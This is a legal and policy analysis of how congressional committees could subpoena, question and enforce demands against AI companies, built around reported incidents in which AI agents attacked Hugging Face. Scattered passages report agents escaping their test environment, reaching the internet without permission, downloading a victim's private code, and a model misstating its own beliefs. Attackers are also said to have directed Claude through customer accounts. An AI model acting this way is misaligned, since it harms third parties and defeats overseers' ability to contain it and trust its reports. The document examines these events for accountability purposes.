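The ban on punishment may matter little in practice. The letter to OpenAI that the Office of Rep. Casar published in August called for an investigation of OpenAI's "culpability", which resembles a trial, but also for federal guardrails to prevent another such incident. If a committee sent a subpoena on the same terms, the call for guardrails would probably be enough to make it valid.

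Witnesses have occasionally won on this ground. In *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1880), the Court ruled against a House inquiry into the collapse of a private real-estate pool, but it has since rejected much of that opinion's reasoning. The Congressional Research Service report *Trump v. Mazars* concludes that the requirement has imposed only a few relatively narrow limits.

*Mazars* made it harder for Congress to get a president's personal papers. Judges in such cases must ask whether the committee could find the information elsewhere and whether the subpoena is broader than necessary. The Congressional Research Service reads these conditions as specific to presidents, and the Court based them on the rivalry between Congress and the presidency, which has no equivalent for a company. OpenAI would benefit if the conditions did cover companies, since it and METR have already published long accounts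 of the Hugging Face attack.

### Authority and pertinency

Witnesses have had more success arguing that a committee went beyond its assigned subject or broke its own rules. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), a committee with authority to investigate "lobbying activities" demanded records from an organisation that sold political books. The Court decided that lobbying meant approaching Congress directly, so the committee had no power to demand them. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Court overturned a conviction because the committee had not followed its own rule on when to question a witness in private.

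Josh Hawley's disaster-management subcommittee looks the most exposed to an argument like Rumely's, since AI agents are not closely related to the subjects in its title. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations would be less exposed. A 2015 Senate resolution let it investigate any crime or lawlessness that affected national health, welfare or safety, and a similar mandate today would easily cover an attack on another company's servers. But courts rarely look closely at the limits of a committee's mandate unless a constitutional right is at stake, so OpenAI would be unwise to rely on this argument.

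The pertinency requirement protects witnesses from having to guess what a committee is investigating. The law makes it a crime to refuse to answer a question "pertinent to the question under inquiry". In *Watkins*, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a witness who had refused to identify people he had known as Communists. The Court reasoned that a witness who risks prosecution must be able to tell what the committee is investigating as clearly as any other element of a crime.

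A company that doubts a question is relevant should therefore object and ask for an explanation. The committee must then state the subject of its inquiry and how the question relates to it. Once the committee has given a reasonable answer, the company can usually no longer rely on the objection. A careful chair will explain the subject and how the questions relate to it in the opening statement.

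The closest precedent for an AI company is a dispute over Backpage, a classified advertising website. In 2015, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was investigating online sex trafficking and subpoenaed Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for records of how the site screened its advertisements. He produced very little. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all his objections in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer* (2016). An appeals court later vacated the decision because the investigation had ended. The decision is therefore not binding, but it is still useful evidence of how a judge might treat a technology company's internal records.

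### Lawsuits and investigations already under way

The fact that a matter is before a court or an agency does not by itself excuse anyone from answering a committee. Companies often say they cannot discuss a matter for this reason, and declining to do so may be sensible legal advice.

*Sinclair v. United States* (1929) also arose from Teapot Dome. Harry Sinclair, an oil executive, refused to answer a Senate committee's questions while the government was pursuing legal proceedings over the leases. The Supreme Court held that Congress could still require answers relevant to its own work, even if they might be useful in those proceedings. It also held that the law against refusing to answer applies to witnesses who come voluntarily. An AI executive who accepts an invitation to testify may therefore still be required to answer some questions.

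In *Hutcheson v. United States* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a witness who had refused to answer a committee's questions while awaiting a criminal trial in state court. His answers could have led to the loss of his liberty, but the Court found that the committee had not asked its questions merely to expose him or to help the prosecution. One opinion in the case tried to distinguish Sinclair's case because the lawsuit there was civil.

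Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI could not refuse a subpoena just because that report might lead to an investigation or a victim might sue. An individual who feared prosecution would have to rely on the right against self-incrimination.

### Constitutional rights that a witness can invoke

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. Innocent people can invoke it too, and it can cover answers that might only lead prosecutors to other evidence. But the right is personal, so a corporation cannot invoke it. OpenAI's chief executive could refuse to answer a question on this ground, but OpenAI would still have to produce its records.

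The protection is much narrower for documents than for speech. The contents of a voluntarily written document are not compelled testimony, however incriminating. An individual can object only when handing over the document would itself reveal something, such as that it exists or that the person has it. This objection would matter for an engineer's private notes if the committee did not know about them, but it would hardly ever help a company withhold its own logs.

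A committee can overcome a Fifth Amendment refusal by asking a court to order the testimony in return for immunity. The request requires a two-thirds vote of the full committee or a majority vote of the chamber, and at least ten days' notice to the attorney general, who can ask for a further delay of 20 days. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against the witness, except in a prosecution for perjury or contempt. A chair might accept that limit for an engineer who saw the early warnings, but it would make less sense for a senior executive whom prosecutors might want to charge.

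The First Amendment applies to congressional investigations, but a court weighs the witness's interest against Congress's need for the information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never relied on the amendment to invalidate a congressional subpoena or reverse a contempt of Congress conviction.

Members of Congress have sometimes protected speech that the courts have not. In 1971, a House subcommittee subpoenaed unused film from the CBS documentary *The Selling of the Pentagon* to see whether the editing was deceptive. CBS's president, Frank Stanton, refused. The subcommittee voted unanimously to cite him for contempt and the full committee agreed by 25 to 13, but the House sent the matter back to the committee after members worried about the effect on the press.

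An AI company could argue that a model's output is speech, or that its training choices resemble a publisher's editorial decisions. Backpage made a similar argument about how it screened advertisements. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that asking about the screening did not restrict what the company could publish. A demand for the logs of a hacking test would interfere even less with speech, since nobody wrote them for an audience.

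The Fourth Amendment protects witnesses from subpoenas that are unreasonably broad or burdensome, but courts apply this standard leniently to Congress. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court accepted a demand for all of an organisation's records, correspondence and memoranda on a subject, partly because the committee could not have known exactly which records existed. When Backpage objected that it would have to go through hundreds of employees' emails, the judge rejected the objection.

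An AI company's best constitutional argument is still that a subpoena demands too much material. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of further break-ins. Congress would find it hard to justify demanding all of them, but could easily justify demanding the complete logs of the four incidents the company found. The company could also propose search terms or a list of staff whose files it would search. When Backpage refused the Senate subcommittee's invitation to discuss such limits, the judge counted the refusal against it.

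### What a company told its lawyers

Attorney-client privilege lets people keep confidential both the legal advice a lawyer gives them and what they tell the lawyer to get it. The privilege is firmly established in court, but its status in Congress is uncertain because judges created it and the Constitution does not mention it.

Congress has traditionally maintained that its committees can choose whether to recognise the privilege. A committee normally weighs its need for the material against the harm of disclosure. It may also consider whether the information is available elsewhere, whether a court would accept the claim and how cooperative the witness has been. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, which could investigate an AI test, lets its chair decide whether to accept such claims, and the chair's decision can be appealed to the committee.

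The Supreme Court cast doubt on this in one sentence of *Mazars*, writing that people who receive congressional subpoenas "have long been understood to retain" certain privileges, such as the one for attorney-client communications. Inside Political Law's *The Supreme Court's Mazars Decision Contains a Significant Suggestion* (2020) argued that that sentence may have dramatically weakened Congress's leverage over privileged documents.

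That probably overstates the sentence's legal force. The sentence was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind other courts. David Rapallo, who has written about Congress and the privilege, called it an "impromptu declaration" because Trump was not relying on attorney-client privilege.

The example the Court cited is also weak support, because neither side gave up its legal position. In 1995, a Senate committee subpoenaed notes of a meeting between White House lawyers and President Clinton's personal lawyers about the Whitewater affair. Clinton claimed the privilege, but the committee's chair said that Congress alone decides whether to accept such claims. After long negotiations, Clinton turned over the notes in return for a concession that he had not waived any privileges.

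The Backpage case nearly clarified whether attorney-client privilege applies in Congress. On 13 September 2016, after the Supreme Court had refused to delay the order against him, Ferrer handed over about 110,000 pages and told the district court for the first time that the privilege protected some of the remaining documents. The judge ruled that he was too late. The appeals court let him keep the disputed documents while it considered the matter, but the subcommittee finished its investigation without them and no longer wanted them. *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2017 Appeals Court Opinion* (Bean, 2020) shows that the court then dismissed the case without deciding the question.

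An AI company should claim attorney-client privilege early and list each document it covers. A committee will often accept a narrow claim, because a court fight could outlast the current Congress. A broad claim over every document copied to a lawyer would make a court fight more likely.

### Trade secrets and classified material

No general privilege protects trade secrets from Congress. The Trade Secrets Act, which companies sometimes cite, restricts when federal officials may reveal business secrets, and the Congressional Research Service finds no sign in the law's history that it was meant to apply to Congress. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher noted that legislative needs can override a trade-secret objection.

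After a company hands over documents, it may be unable to get them back or stop Congress from publishing them. Ferrer asked the appeals court to make the Senate return or destroy Backpage's documents, or at least stop publishing them. The court said it could not, because the Constitution protects Congress's use of material in its possession. By then, the subcommittee had published some of the documents in a long appendix to its report. The judges left open whether a court could stop the release of material unrelated to legislative work.

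A company with valuable secrets must therefore negotiate before it delivers them. It can ask to remove some details or to show the documents without handing over copies. *Mazars* describes a useful model from the Reagan administration, when a House committee threatened to hold the interior secretary in contempt for withholding documents. The administration finally made all the documents available for one day, but only to members of Congress, who could not photocopy them and could take very few notes.

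An AI company cannot classify its own secrets, because only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls can be classified, such as the results of a government test of a model. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do. The Congressional Research Service concludes that classification alone is probably not a legal reason to withhold information from Congress.

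In practice, a company that held such material would face conflicting demands from the committee and the agency that classified it. The agency might argue that members had no need to know, or claim a separate privilege for national security secrets. The company's safest course would be to tell the committee that the material exists and let the agency arrange a closed session. A few classified pages would not justify withholding the rest of its files.

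### Customers' conversations

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from revealing their contents. Its exceptions include the customer's consent and a search warrant, but not a congressional subpoena. The law could therefore limit what Congress can obtain from a company after an attack like the 2025 espionage campaign, in which outsiders instructed Claude through customer accounts.

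It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act would block a committee's subpoena. Courts have held that companies cannot withhold documents from Congress merely because a law restricts their release to the public, since giving documents to a committee does not make them public. That reasoning fits the Act less well, because it restricts disclosure to anyone. It is also debatable whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. No court appears to have settled either question.

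A committee could avoid most of this problem by requesting only a description of the attackers' methods, or transcripts with innocent customers' details removed. The Backpage subpoena excluded information that would identify the site's users, and the judge treated this as evidence that the subpoena did little harm to free speech.

In the break-ins during testing, the developer or its contractor wrote the instructions, so no customer conversations needed protection. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore could not cite customer privacy as a general reason to withhold the logs of their own tests.

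### Which records of an AI incident a committee could get

No court has ruled on a congressional subpoena for the records of an AI hacking incident. The conclusions below are predictions, and several rely on the Backpage decision, which no longer has legal force.

| Record | Could a committee compel it? | Best objection | Tested in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs and reasoning traces | Very probably | Volume and trade secrets | Only by analogy with Backpage |
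| Task prompts and scoring rules | Very probably | Publication could spoil the test | No |
| Internal risk classifications | Almost certainly | None of much weight | Only by analogy with Backpage |
| Staff messages about the incident | Almost certainly | Burden, or legal advice in some messages | Yes, in the Backpage case |
| Details of unpatched flaws | Yes in law, but a committee may not want them | Danger of a leak | No |
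| A victim company's data | A description, but probably not all the contents | Pertinency and privacy | No |
| Unreleased model weights | Probably not | Pertinency | No |
| A report by outside lawyers | Uncertain | Attorney-client privilege | Not conclusively |

Agent logs are the most important of these records, and a company has little basis for withholding them. They show when the agents left the test environment, what they did outside it and whether anyone could have stopped them. Congress could use this to write rules on testing. OpenAI would also have trouble arguing that review was impractical, because it let three outside researchers read much of the evidence over six days.

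Reasoning traces are the text that a model writes while it works out what to do. Developers often keep them private because competitors could use them to train rival models. That risk is a reason to show some of the traces to committee staff in a secure room, but it doesn't give the company a right to refuse. The traces are especially relevant because OpenAI and METR gave different explanations of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. But a committee would need to read them carefully, because Anthropic found that it had trusted Claude's statements about its own beliefs too much.

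The task prompts (the instructions the agents received) and the scoring rules would help resolve the same disagreement. If a committee published them, future models might learn the answers in training, which would make the test less useful, so the company could reasonably ask the committee to keep them confidential.

Internal risk classifications record how dangerous a developer thought a model was and which safeguards the model therefore needed. OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework. In the closely parallel Backpage case, Congress had given websites legal protection partly to encourage them to police themselves, and the judge accepted that Congress could examine how well this was working. A committee could likewise ask whether AI developers follow their own safety policies before deciding whether to impose rules by law.

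Private companies lack the limited privilege that government agencies have for internal deliberations, though they sometimes argue that their staff need to discuss risks freely without outsiders reading every draft. A committee could therefore demand the messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed the alarm of 27 June and decided that the test could continue. It should name the incident, the dates and the teams involved, because a request for every message about safety would be much easier to challenge. The company could then remove passages in which staff sought legal advice.

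Casar asked in his letter how many unpatched flaws (software weaknesses the maker has not yet fixed) OpenAI's models had discovered, whether the company had told the software's makers, and whether other users were still exposed. These are legitimate questions, and the company can answer them without helping an attacker. Instructions for exploiting a flaw are far more dangerous and add little to a debate about legislation. No clear privilege protects such instructions, so the company would have to persuade the committee to wait for a fix or accept a summary.

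A victim's data should be harder for a committee to get. OpenAI's agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and a committee has good reason to ask what was in them and whether OpenAI kept copies, but much less reason to read the code. If the files contained information about private individuals, the Supreme Court's warnings about needless exposure would apply more strongly.

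Hugging Face might be able to go to court before OpenAI handed anything over. A company usually cannot sue to block a subpoena addressed to it. To contest one, it must refuse to comply and defend the refusal later. Courts have been more willing to hear a challenge from someone whose records are held by a neutral third party, as Trump's were in *Mazars*. OpenAI is not neutral about a break-in by its own agents, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face could use this route. OpenAI might have a better chance if a committee subpoenaed its records from an outside data-storage company.

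A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so the weights are often a developer's most valuable secret. Their form as a data file would not protect them from a Senate subpoena, because the law that lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court covers documents "or other materials of any kind". But a committee would learn little from the weights unless it had experts to run the model, and it could learn more by questioning the people who had already tested it.

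A company should have a good argument that its unreleased weights are not pertinent, or that demanding them is unreasonable. The argument would weaken if the committee had a detailed plan for independent testing and a secure place to do it. Even then, it would be better for the company to run the model on its own machines for the committee's experts, because a leak could not be undone and no court could order the committee to return its copy.

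A company has its best chance of withholding a record under an established privilege when the record is a report by outside lawyers. The claim is strongest if the lawyers investigated to give legal advice and the company kept their report confidential. It weakens if executives quote the report in public as proof that they acted properly. A committee could still demand the logs and messages the lawyers read, because hiring lawyers does not make the underlying facts secret. METR's investigation of OpenAI was not legal advice, and a company could not withhold similar work just by sending a copy to its lawyers.

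A company can more easily keep its lawyers' analysis private if it promptly produces the logs and staff messages, because the committee can then draw its own conclusions from them. Withholding the logs as well gives the committee a reason to insist on seeing the analysis.

### What no committee can order

A subpoena can require people to testify and hand over material they have, but it cannot make a company change how it operates. That would require a new law, or an agency or court using its existing powers.

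A committee therefore cannot order a developer to pause training. In his letter, Casar noted that Sam Altman had told an interviewer OpenAI "paused training" after the attack, and asked why the company had considered it safe to resume. A committee could compel Altman to answer that question. If it found the answer alarming, it could ask for another pause or propose a law requiring one, but OpenAI could keep training in the meantime.

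A committee can demand records of the safeguards that failed and ask an executive to promise better ones, but it cannot require a developer to disconnect its tests from the internet, hire an independent evaluator or stop using a particular contractor.

Casar also asked OpenAI to release its logs publicly. A committee could not order the company to publish them, but it could subpoena the logs and publish them itself. Its rules might require a vote before publication, particularly if it had received the logs in a closed session.

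A committee also cannot fine a company for a break-in or award damages to the victims. A hearing can properly examine Hawley's question about whether developers should pay for the harm their systems cause, but only a law could create a new duty to pay, and a court or agency would have to enforce it. The committee even has to rely on others to punish a company that defies a subpoena.

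## What happens when a company refuses or a witness lies

Sam Altman broke no law by staying away from Josh Hawley's hearing on 30 September 2026, because he was not defying a subpoena. If a company defies a subpoena without valid grounds, Congress can respond in three ways.

| Method | What it can achieve | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt: Congress asks a prosecutor to bring charges | Punishment, but no documents | Nine to 17 months from referral to conviction in two recent cases; often no charge at all |
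| Civil enforcement: Congress asks a judge to order compliance | Documents or testimony | About six months from the Senate's vote in the Backpage case; two years or more for the House |
| Inherent contempt: Congress detains the person itself | Pressure to comply | Unknown, since neither chamber has used it since 1935 |

### Criminal contempt

Anyone who wilfully defies a congressional subpoena, or appears but refuses to answer a pertinent question, commits a misdemeanour under 2 U.S.C. 192. The penalty is one to twelve months in jail and a fine of $100 to $1,000, according to PolicyRisk's *§192 Refusal of Witness to Testify or Produce Papers*, though general federal law allows larger fines. A company cannot go to jail, so the threat matters most to an executive named in the subpoena.

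The procedure, set out partly in 2 U.S.C. 194, normally has five steps:

1. The committee votes to report the refusal to its chamber.
2. The full House or Senate votes on a contempt resolution. A simple majority is enough in the House, but a contested resolution needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate.
3. The Speaker of the House or the president of the Senate certifies the facts to the US attorney for the District of Columbia.
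4. The US attorney decides whether to take the case to a grand jury.
5. If the grand jury indicts, the case goes to trial.

Section 194 describes the fourth step as the prosecutor's duty, but the Justice Department treats it as a choice. In June 2024 the House voted 216 to 207 to hold the attorney general, Merrick Garland, in contempt for withholding recordings of an interview with President Biden. Two days later the department declined to prosecute, as CBS News' *Justice Department says it won't prosecute Merrick Garland after House contempt vote* reported. Garland relied on the president's claim of executive privilege, which no AI company could do, but a company with allies in the administration might still reasonably hope that the department would decline to prosecute it.

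Prosecutors charged Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former Trump advisers who defied the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Juries convicted Bannon nine months after the House referred him for prosecution, and Navarro 17 months after his referral. Each received a four-month sentence, according to Scripps News' *Senate committee votes to hold Dr. Fauci in contempt of Congress*. The Justice Department has since asked a court to dismiss Bannon's case. Kalmbacher (2026) reported in *Judge declines DOJ's 'conclusory' request to dismiss Steve Bannon's contempt conviction* that the judge refused in August 2026 because the government had not explained its reasons.

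That same month, the Senate homeland security committee voted along party lines to hold Anthony Fauci, the government's former infectious-disease chief, in contempt for invoking the Fifth Amendment more than 100 times. The committee tried to refer the case without a vote of the full Senate. Its chair, Rand Paul, did not want to spend time on a floor vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate committee votes to hold Anthony Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Peters, the ranking member, doubted that a referral without one would be valid. By late August the prosecution had stalled because administration officials had doubts about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026). An AI executive referred in the same way could argue that the referral was invalid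 because the full Senate had not voted on it.

Peters also pointed out that criminal contempt does not make a witness answer questions or produce documents, according to WUSF's *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026). A committee that wants an AI company's logs could therefore secure a conviction without obtaining them.

### The Steward case

Ralph de la Torre was chief executive of Steward Health Care, which ran 31 hospitals and filed for bankruptcy on 6 May 2024. The Senate health committee invited him to testify, and after he declined, it voted on 25 July to subpoena him for a hearing on 12 September. He did not attend, and told the committee by letter that he was invoking the Fifth Amendment.

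Cassidy and Sanders (2026), the committee's chair and ranking member, write that the committee then voted 20 to 0 for criminal contempt on 19 September and that the Senate adopted the resolution unanimously. The Senate vote, on 25 September, was its first of this kind since 1971, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Senate Finds Corporate CEO In Contempt of Congress, Refers for Criminal Prosecution* (2024).

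De la Torre sued the committee five days later and lost twice. A district judge dismissed the case in September 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 July 2026. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over legislative acts, which include issuing a subpoena and voting on contempt. The court also held that a subpoenaed witness must appear at the hearing and invoke the Fifth Amendment in response to specific questions (Arnold & Porter, *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms That Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth*, 2026). The same rule would apply to an AI engineer who feared prosecution.

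Yet de la Torre had faced few consequences in the criminal courts for his refusal. On 6 August 2026, almost two years after the Senate's vote, Cassidy and Sanders wrote to the acting attorney general to complain that the US attorney had not acted. Both parties had supported the referral, with no votes against it, so partisanship in Congress cannot explain the delay.

The committee had also approved a resolution for civil enforcement, but the full Senate adopted only the criminal one. A lawsuit might have brought de la Torre to a hearing, where he could still have refused to answer. A lawsuit would be more useful against an AI company, which cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment.

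### Civil enforcement and the Backpage case

The Senate can sue under 28 U.S.C. 1365, which lets the federal district court in Washington enforce Senate subpoenas. The committee must first approve the lawsuit by majority vote and send the Senate a report. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 2, §288d*, the report must describe the witness's objections and compare a lawsuit with the two kinds of contempt. If the full Senate agrees, its lawyers file the suit. A witness who disobeys the judge's order is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose penalties until the witness complies.

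According to OpenJurist's *28 USC 1365*, the law covers subpoenas to "any natural person" and to entities acting under state authority. It is debatable whether an ordinary company fits either description. A committee can avoid the problem by addressing its subpoena to the chief executive, as the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did in its second attempt to get records from Backpage. Most of the dates below come from Tatel (2017), the appeals court's opinion in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Carl Ferrer*.

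| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | The subcommittee asked Backpage how it screened advertisements |
| 7 July 2015 | It subpoenaed the company, which objected under the First Amendment |
| 1 October 2015 | It withdrew that subpoena and sent a new one to Carl Ferrer, the chief executive |
| 17 March 2016 | The Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce the subpoena in court |
| 5 August 2016 | A judge ordered Ferrer to comply within ten days |
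| 13 September 2016 | The Supreme Court refused to delay the order, and Ferrer delivered about 110,000 pages |
| Late November 2016 | Ferrer delivered the remaining documents for which he claimed no privilege |
| 10 January 2017 | The subcommittee held its last hearing and published its report |

The Senate got most of what it wanted within six months of voting to sue, which is fast for a contested lawsuit. But it had already spent 11 months on questions, two subpoenas and extended deadlines. The timetable also depended on three courts refusing to suspend the order while Ferrer appealed, and an AI company with a stronger argument might win a suspension.

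Ferrer's experience also shows why a company might risk disobeying a judge. His objections to producing the documents became moot once the Senate had them. The appeals court noted that a witness can preserve an appeal by refusing to comply and being held in contempt, though few chief executives would want to do that over the logs of a failed test.

The House has no equivalent law. It has to authorise a lawsuit itself, usually by resolution, and then persuade a court that it has the right to sue. Co-Equal's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* describes the extent of the House's authority to sue as uncertain, although courts ruled that House committees had standing in a dispute over testimony from Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed McGahn in April 2019 and did not interview him until June 2021. A private company could not raise the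 arguments about presidential power that slowed that case, but it could still dispute the House's right to sue.

### Detention by Congress

Each chamber can also enforce a subpoena without a prosecutor or a judge. It votes to have its sergeant-at-arms, the officer in charge of security, arrest the witness. The chamber then hears the witness's defence and can order the witness detained. *McGrain v. Daugherty* reached the Supreme Court because the Senate had arrested the attorney general's brother this way.

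The Senate last used the power in 1935, against a lawyer who had let clients remove subpoenaed papers. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* concludes that the power still exists but has practical limits. A chamber would have to spend floor time on something like a trial and find somewhere to hold the witness, who would immediately ask a court for release. Senators seem very unlikely to do this to the head of an AI company when a lawsuit is available.

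### A subpoena overtaken by the new Congress

Suppose a committee chair signs a subpoena on 10 December 2026 for the complete logs of the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The logs are due on 21 December. OpenAI offers a summary but refuses to hand over the rest, arguing that the demand is too broad. The table gives estimates of what would follow, assuming that the new chairs still want the logs and that a Senate lawsuit moves as fast as the one against Ferrer.

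| Date | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2026 | OpenAI refuses | OpenAI refuses |
| 3 January 2027 | The subpoena lapses | The subpoena probably stays in force |
| Early February | The new chair signs a new subpoena | The committee votes to recommend a lawsuit |
| 1 March | OpenAI refuses again | The Senate authorises the lawsuit |
| April | The House authorises a lawsuit | The judge considers OpenAI's objections |
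| Late July | The parties may still be arguing over the House's right to sue | The judge orders OpenAI to comply |
| Late August | No documents yet | OpenAI delivers most of the logs |

Each new House starts again because voters elect all its members every two years. Only about a third of senators face election at a time, so the Senate treats itself as a continuing body. Section 1365 reflects this by letting a pending Senate lawsuit survive the end of a session if the Senate or the committee certifies that it still wants the material, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 28, §1365*. The Backpage inquiry continued into a new Congress, which began a week before the inquiry's final hearing.

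The Senate timetable could easily slip. Maggie Hassan, the likely chair of the homeland security committee, would have to adopt a Republican's subpoena, and might prefer to issue a new one to avoid doubt. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they would probably need some Republican votes to authorise a lawsuit. The Backpage and Steward votes suggest that Democrats could get that support if the subject did not become partisan.

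A House committee could, in theory, vote for criminal contempt and get the full House to agree before 3 January, but its chair would have less than two weeks over Christmas to arrange both votes. A referral made in time would still stand after that Congress ended. Navarro was tried in September 2023, after control of the House had passed to the other party and the committee he defied no longer existed.

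OpenAI would therefore gain about two months by resisting a House subpoena in December, and perhaps much longer if the new chair lost interest. It could not safely use that time to delete records, because the law against destroying them, 18 U.S.C. 1512, can apply before an official proceeding begins.

### What the law says about lying to Congress

For a company, giving Congress a false answer can be a more serious crime than refusing to answer. The three most relevant federal laws each carry up to five years in prison.

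| Offence | Does it require an oath? | What prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury, 18 U.S.C. 1621 | Yes | The witness wilfully said something material without believing it was true |
| False statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | No | The person knowingly and wilfully lied about, or concealed, something material |
| Obstruction, 18 U.S.C. 1505 | No | The person corruptly interfered with an inquiry by a chamber or committee |

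An oath makes perjury charges possible, but lying in an unsworn briefing or a written reply can also be a crime. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to making false statements to Congress in a letter to two committees.

Apart from administrative matters, section 1001 applies to statements to Congress only in an investigation or review under the authority of a committee or another official body of Congress. It would probably not apply if OpenAI lied in its reply to Greg Casar, who wrote without a committee's authority, but it probably would if OpenAI told the same lie in a briefing for Andy Ogles's subcommittee. Members of the minority therefore have less legal protection against a false answer.

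Obstruction covers conduct as well as words. Hiding or altering logs that a committee has requested could qualify, and so could pressing an engineer to mislead the committee's staff. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, so a company does not obstruct an inquiry just by claiming a privilege openly and in good faith.

### Why prosecutors rarely bring these cases

To convict someone of lying to Congress, prosecutors must prove that the person knew the statement was false. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department investigated but charged none of them with perjury.

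A recent case shows how hard it can be to prove that a witness lied. On 23 October 2026 prosecutors announced charges against two former FBI officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, over interviews they gave the House Judiciary Committee in 2023 about FBI investigations involving Hunter Biden, the former president's son. Some of the disputed answers were hedged, such as Floris's "At least not to me", according to Mundo Now's *Former FBI Officials Charged With Lying to Congress About Hunter Biden* (2026).

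Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui dismissed the case on 2 November because prosecutors had not shown probable cause, a much lower standard than they would face at trial. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Failed FBI Case Gets a 'Horror Film Ending' From Federal Judge* quotes him as saying, "Without motive, without direct evidence, I have nothing." Prosecutors could still ask a grand jury to indict, because the dismissal was not an acquittal.

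Faruqui also wrote that the prosecution followed a public command from the president. As with contempt, Congress cannot bring charges itself, so the administration in office decides which witnesses to prosecute. These cases are rare, but prosecutors generally have five years to bring one, and they charged Floris and Benavides three years after their interviews. An answer an AI executive gives in late 2026 could therefore lead to charges under the next president.

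### A vague answer, an omission and a blog post

In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it is evasive and misleading. The Court expected the questioner to notice the evasion and ask again. Suppose a senator asks an OpenAI executive when the company first knew that its agents had reached the internet, and the executive replies under oath that staff identified the attack in July. That is true of the attack, but an internal team had noticed some forbidden internet access in late May. The senator would do better to ask whether anyone at OpenAI knew of any forbidden internet access before July, and to require a yes or no.

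The executive could still truthfully say that they had no personal knowledge of it. The committee can then ask the company to search its records and answer in writing, or question the engineers who received the warnings.

Leaving a fact out is usually even safer for the witness. An executive who describes the alarm of 19 July has no general duty to volunteer the one on 27 June. This changes if the committee asked for every alarm and the executive presents an incomplete list as complete. It also changes if a subpoena demands the records and the company secretly holds some back, which could be both contempt and obstruction. Section 1001 forbids concealing a material fact through a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose the fact. Unlike a friendly request for a briefing, a precise subpoena creates that duty for documents.

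A blog post normally falls outside all three laws because the company is addressing the public, not Congress. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July left out the earlier warnings, but nobody had sworn to it or sent it as a reply to a committee. If a company later gave such a post to a committee as its answer, or an executive vouched for it under oath, any statement they knew to be false could be a crime.

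Whether a false statement is a crime can also depend on when the witness makes it. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had believed they were in a simulation, and in September it withdrew much of that explanation. An executive who sincerely repeated the July version to a committee in August would have committed no crime. Repeating it in October, after reading the correction, would have been much harder to defend.

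## The forms a hearing takes, and who sits in the witness chair

The laws against lying to Congress help a committee only if it asks the right question of someone who knows the answer. Committees rarely did both at the main public hearings on AI and hacking between December 2025 and September 2026. Anthropic sent a well-informed witness, but members used some of their time with him to ask about immigration and computer chips. Nobody from OpenAI testified at the hearing about its agents.

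### Five ways to question a company

| Form | Who usually answers | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-committee hearing | A chief executive | Public promises and positions on new laws | Many members, with little time each |
| Subcommittee hearing | Heads of security or testing teams | How an attack worked and how the company noticed it | The witness may be unable to speak for the whole company |
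| Panel of outside experts | Evaluators, academics and former employees | Criticism of the company and ideas for laws | Little direct knowledge of the company's decisions |
| Closed or classified session | Company staff or government officials | Unpatched flaws, victims' names and intelligence about attackers | The public cannot check the answers |
| Private meeting | An executive | Frank conversation | Usually no oath and no transcript |

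The size of the committee strongly affects how much time members have to question witnesses. The House Committee on Homeland Security's printed record of a full-committee hearing on AI in the previous Congress lists 22 members as present. At five minutes each, one round of questions would have lasted almost two hours, and no member could have stayed on a subject for more than five minutes. When two of the committee's subcommittees held a joint hearing in December 2025, only eight members asked questions, and the chair had time for an open conversation with the witnesses afterwards.

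Outside experts are the easiest witnesses to get at short notice. About a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Asad Ramzanali about the incident at a hearing. Ramzanali directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre. He could discuss whether the government should test AI models, but not what OpenAI's staff had known.

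A House committee can vote to close a hearing if open testimony would endanger national security, and a Senate committee can also close one to protect certain trade secrets. Witnesses can still testify under oath, and a stenographer can record what they say. A closed hearing would suit questions about exactly how OpenAI's agents got past their barriers, since a public answer might help someone repeat the attack.

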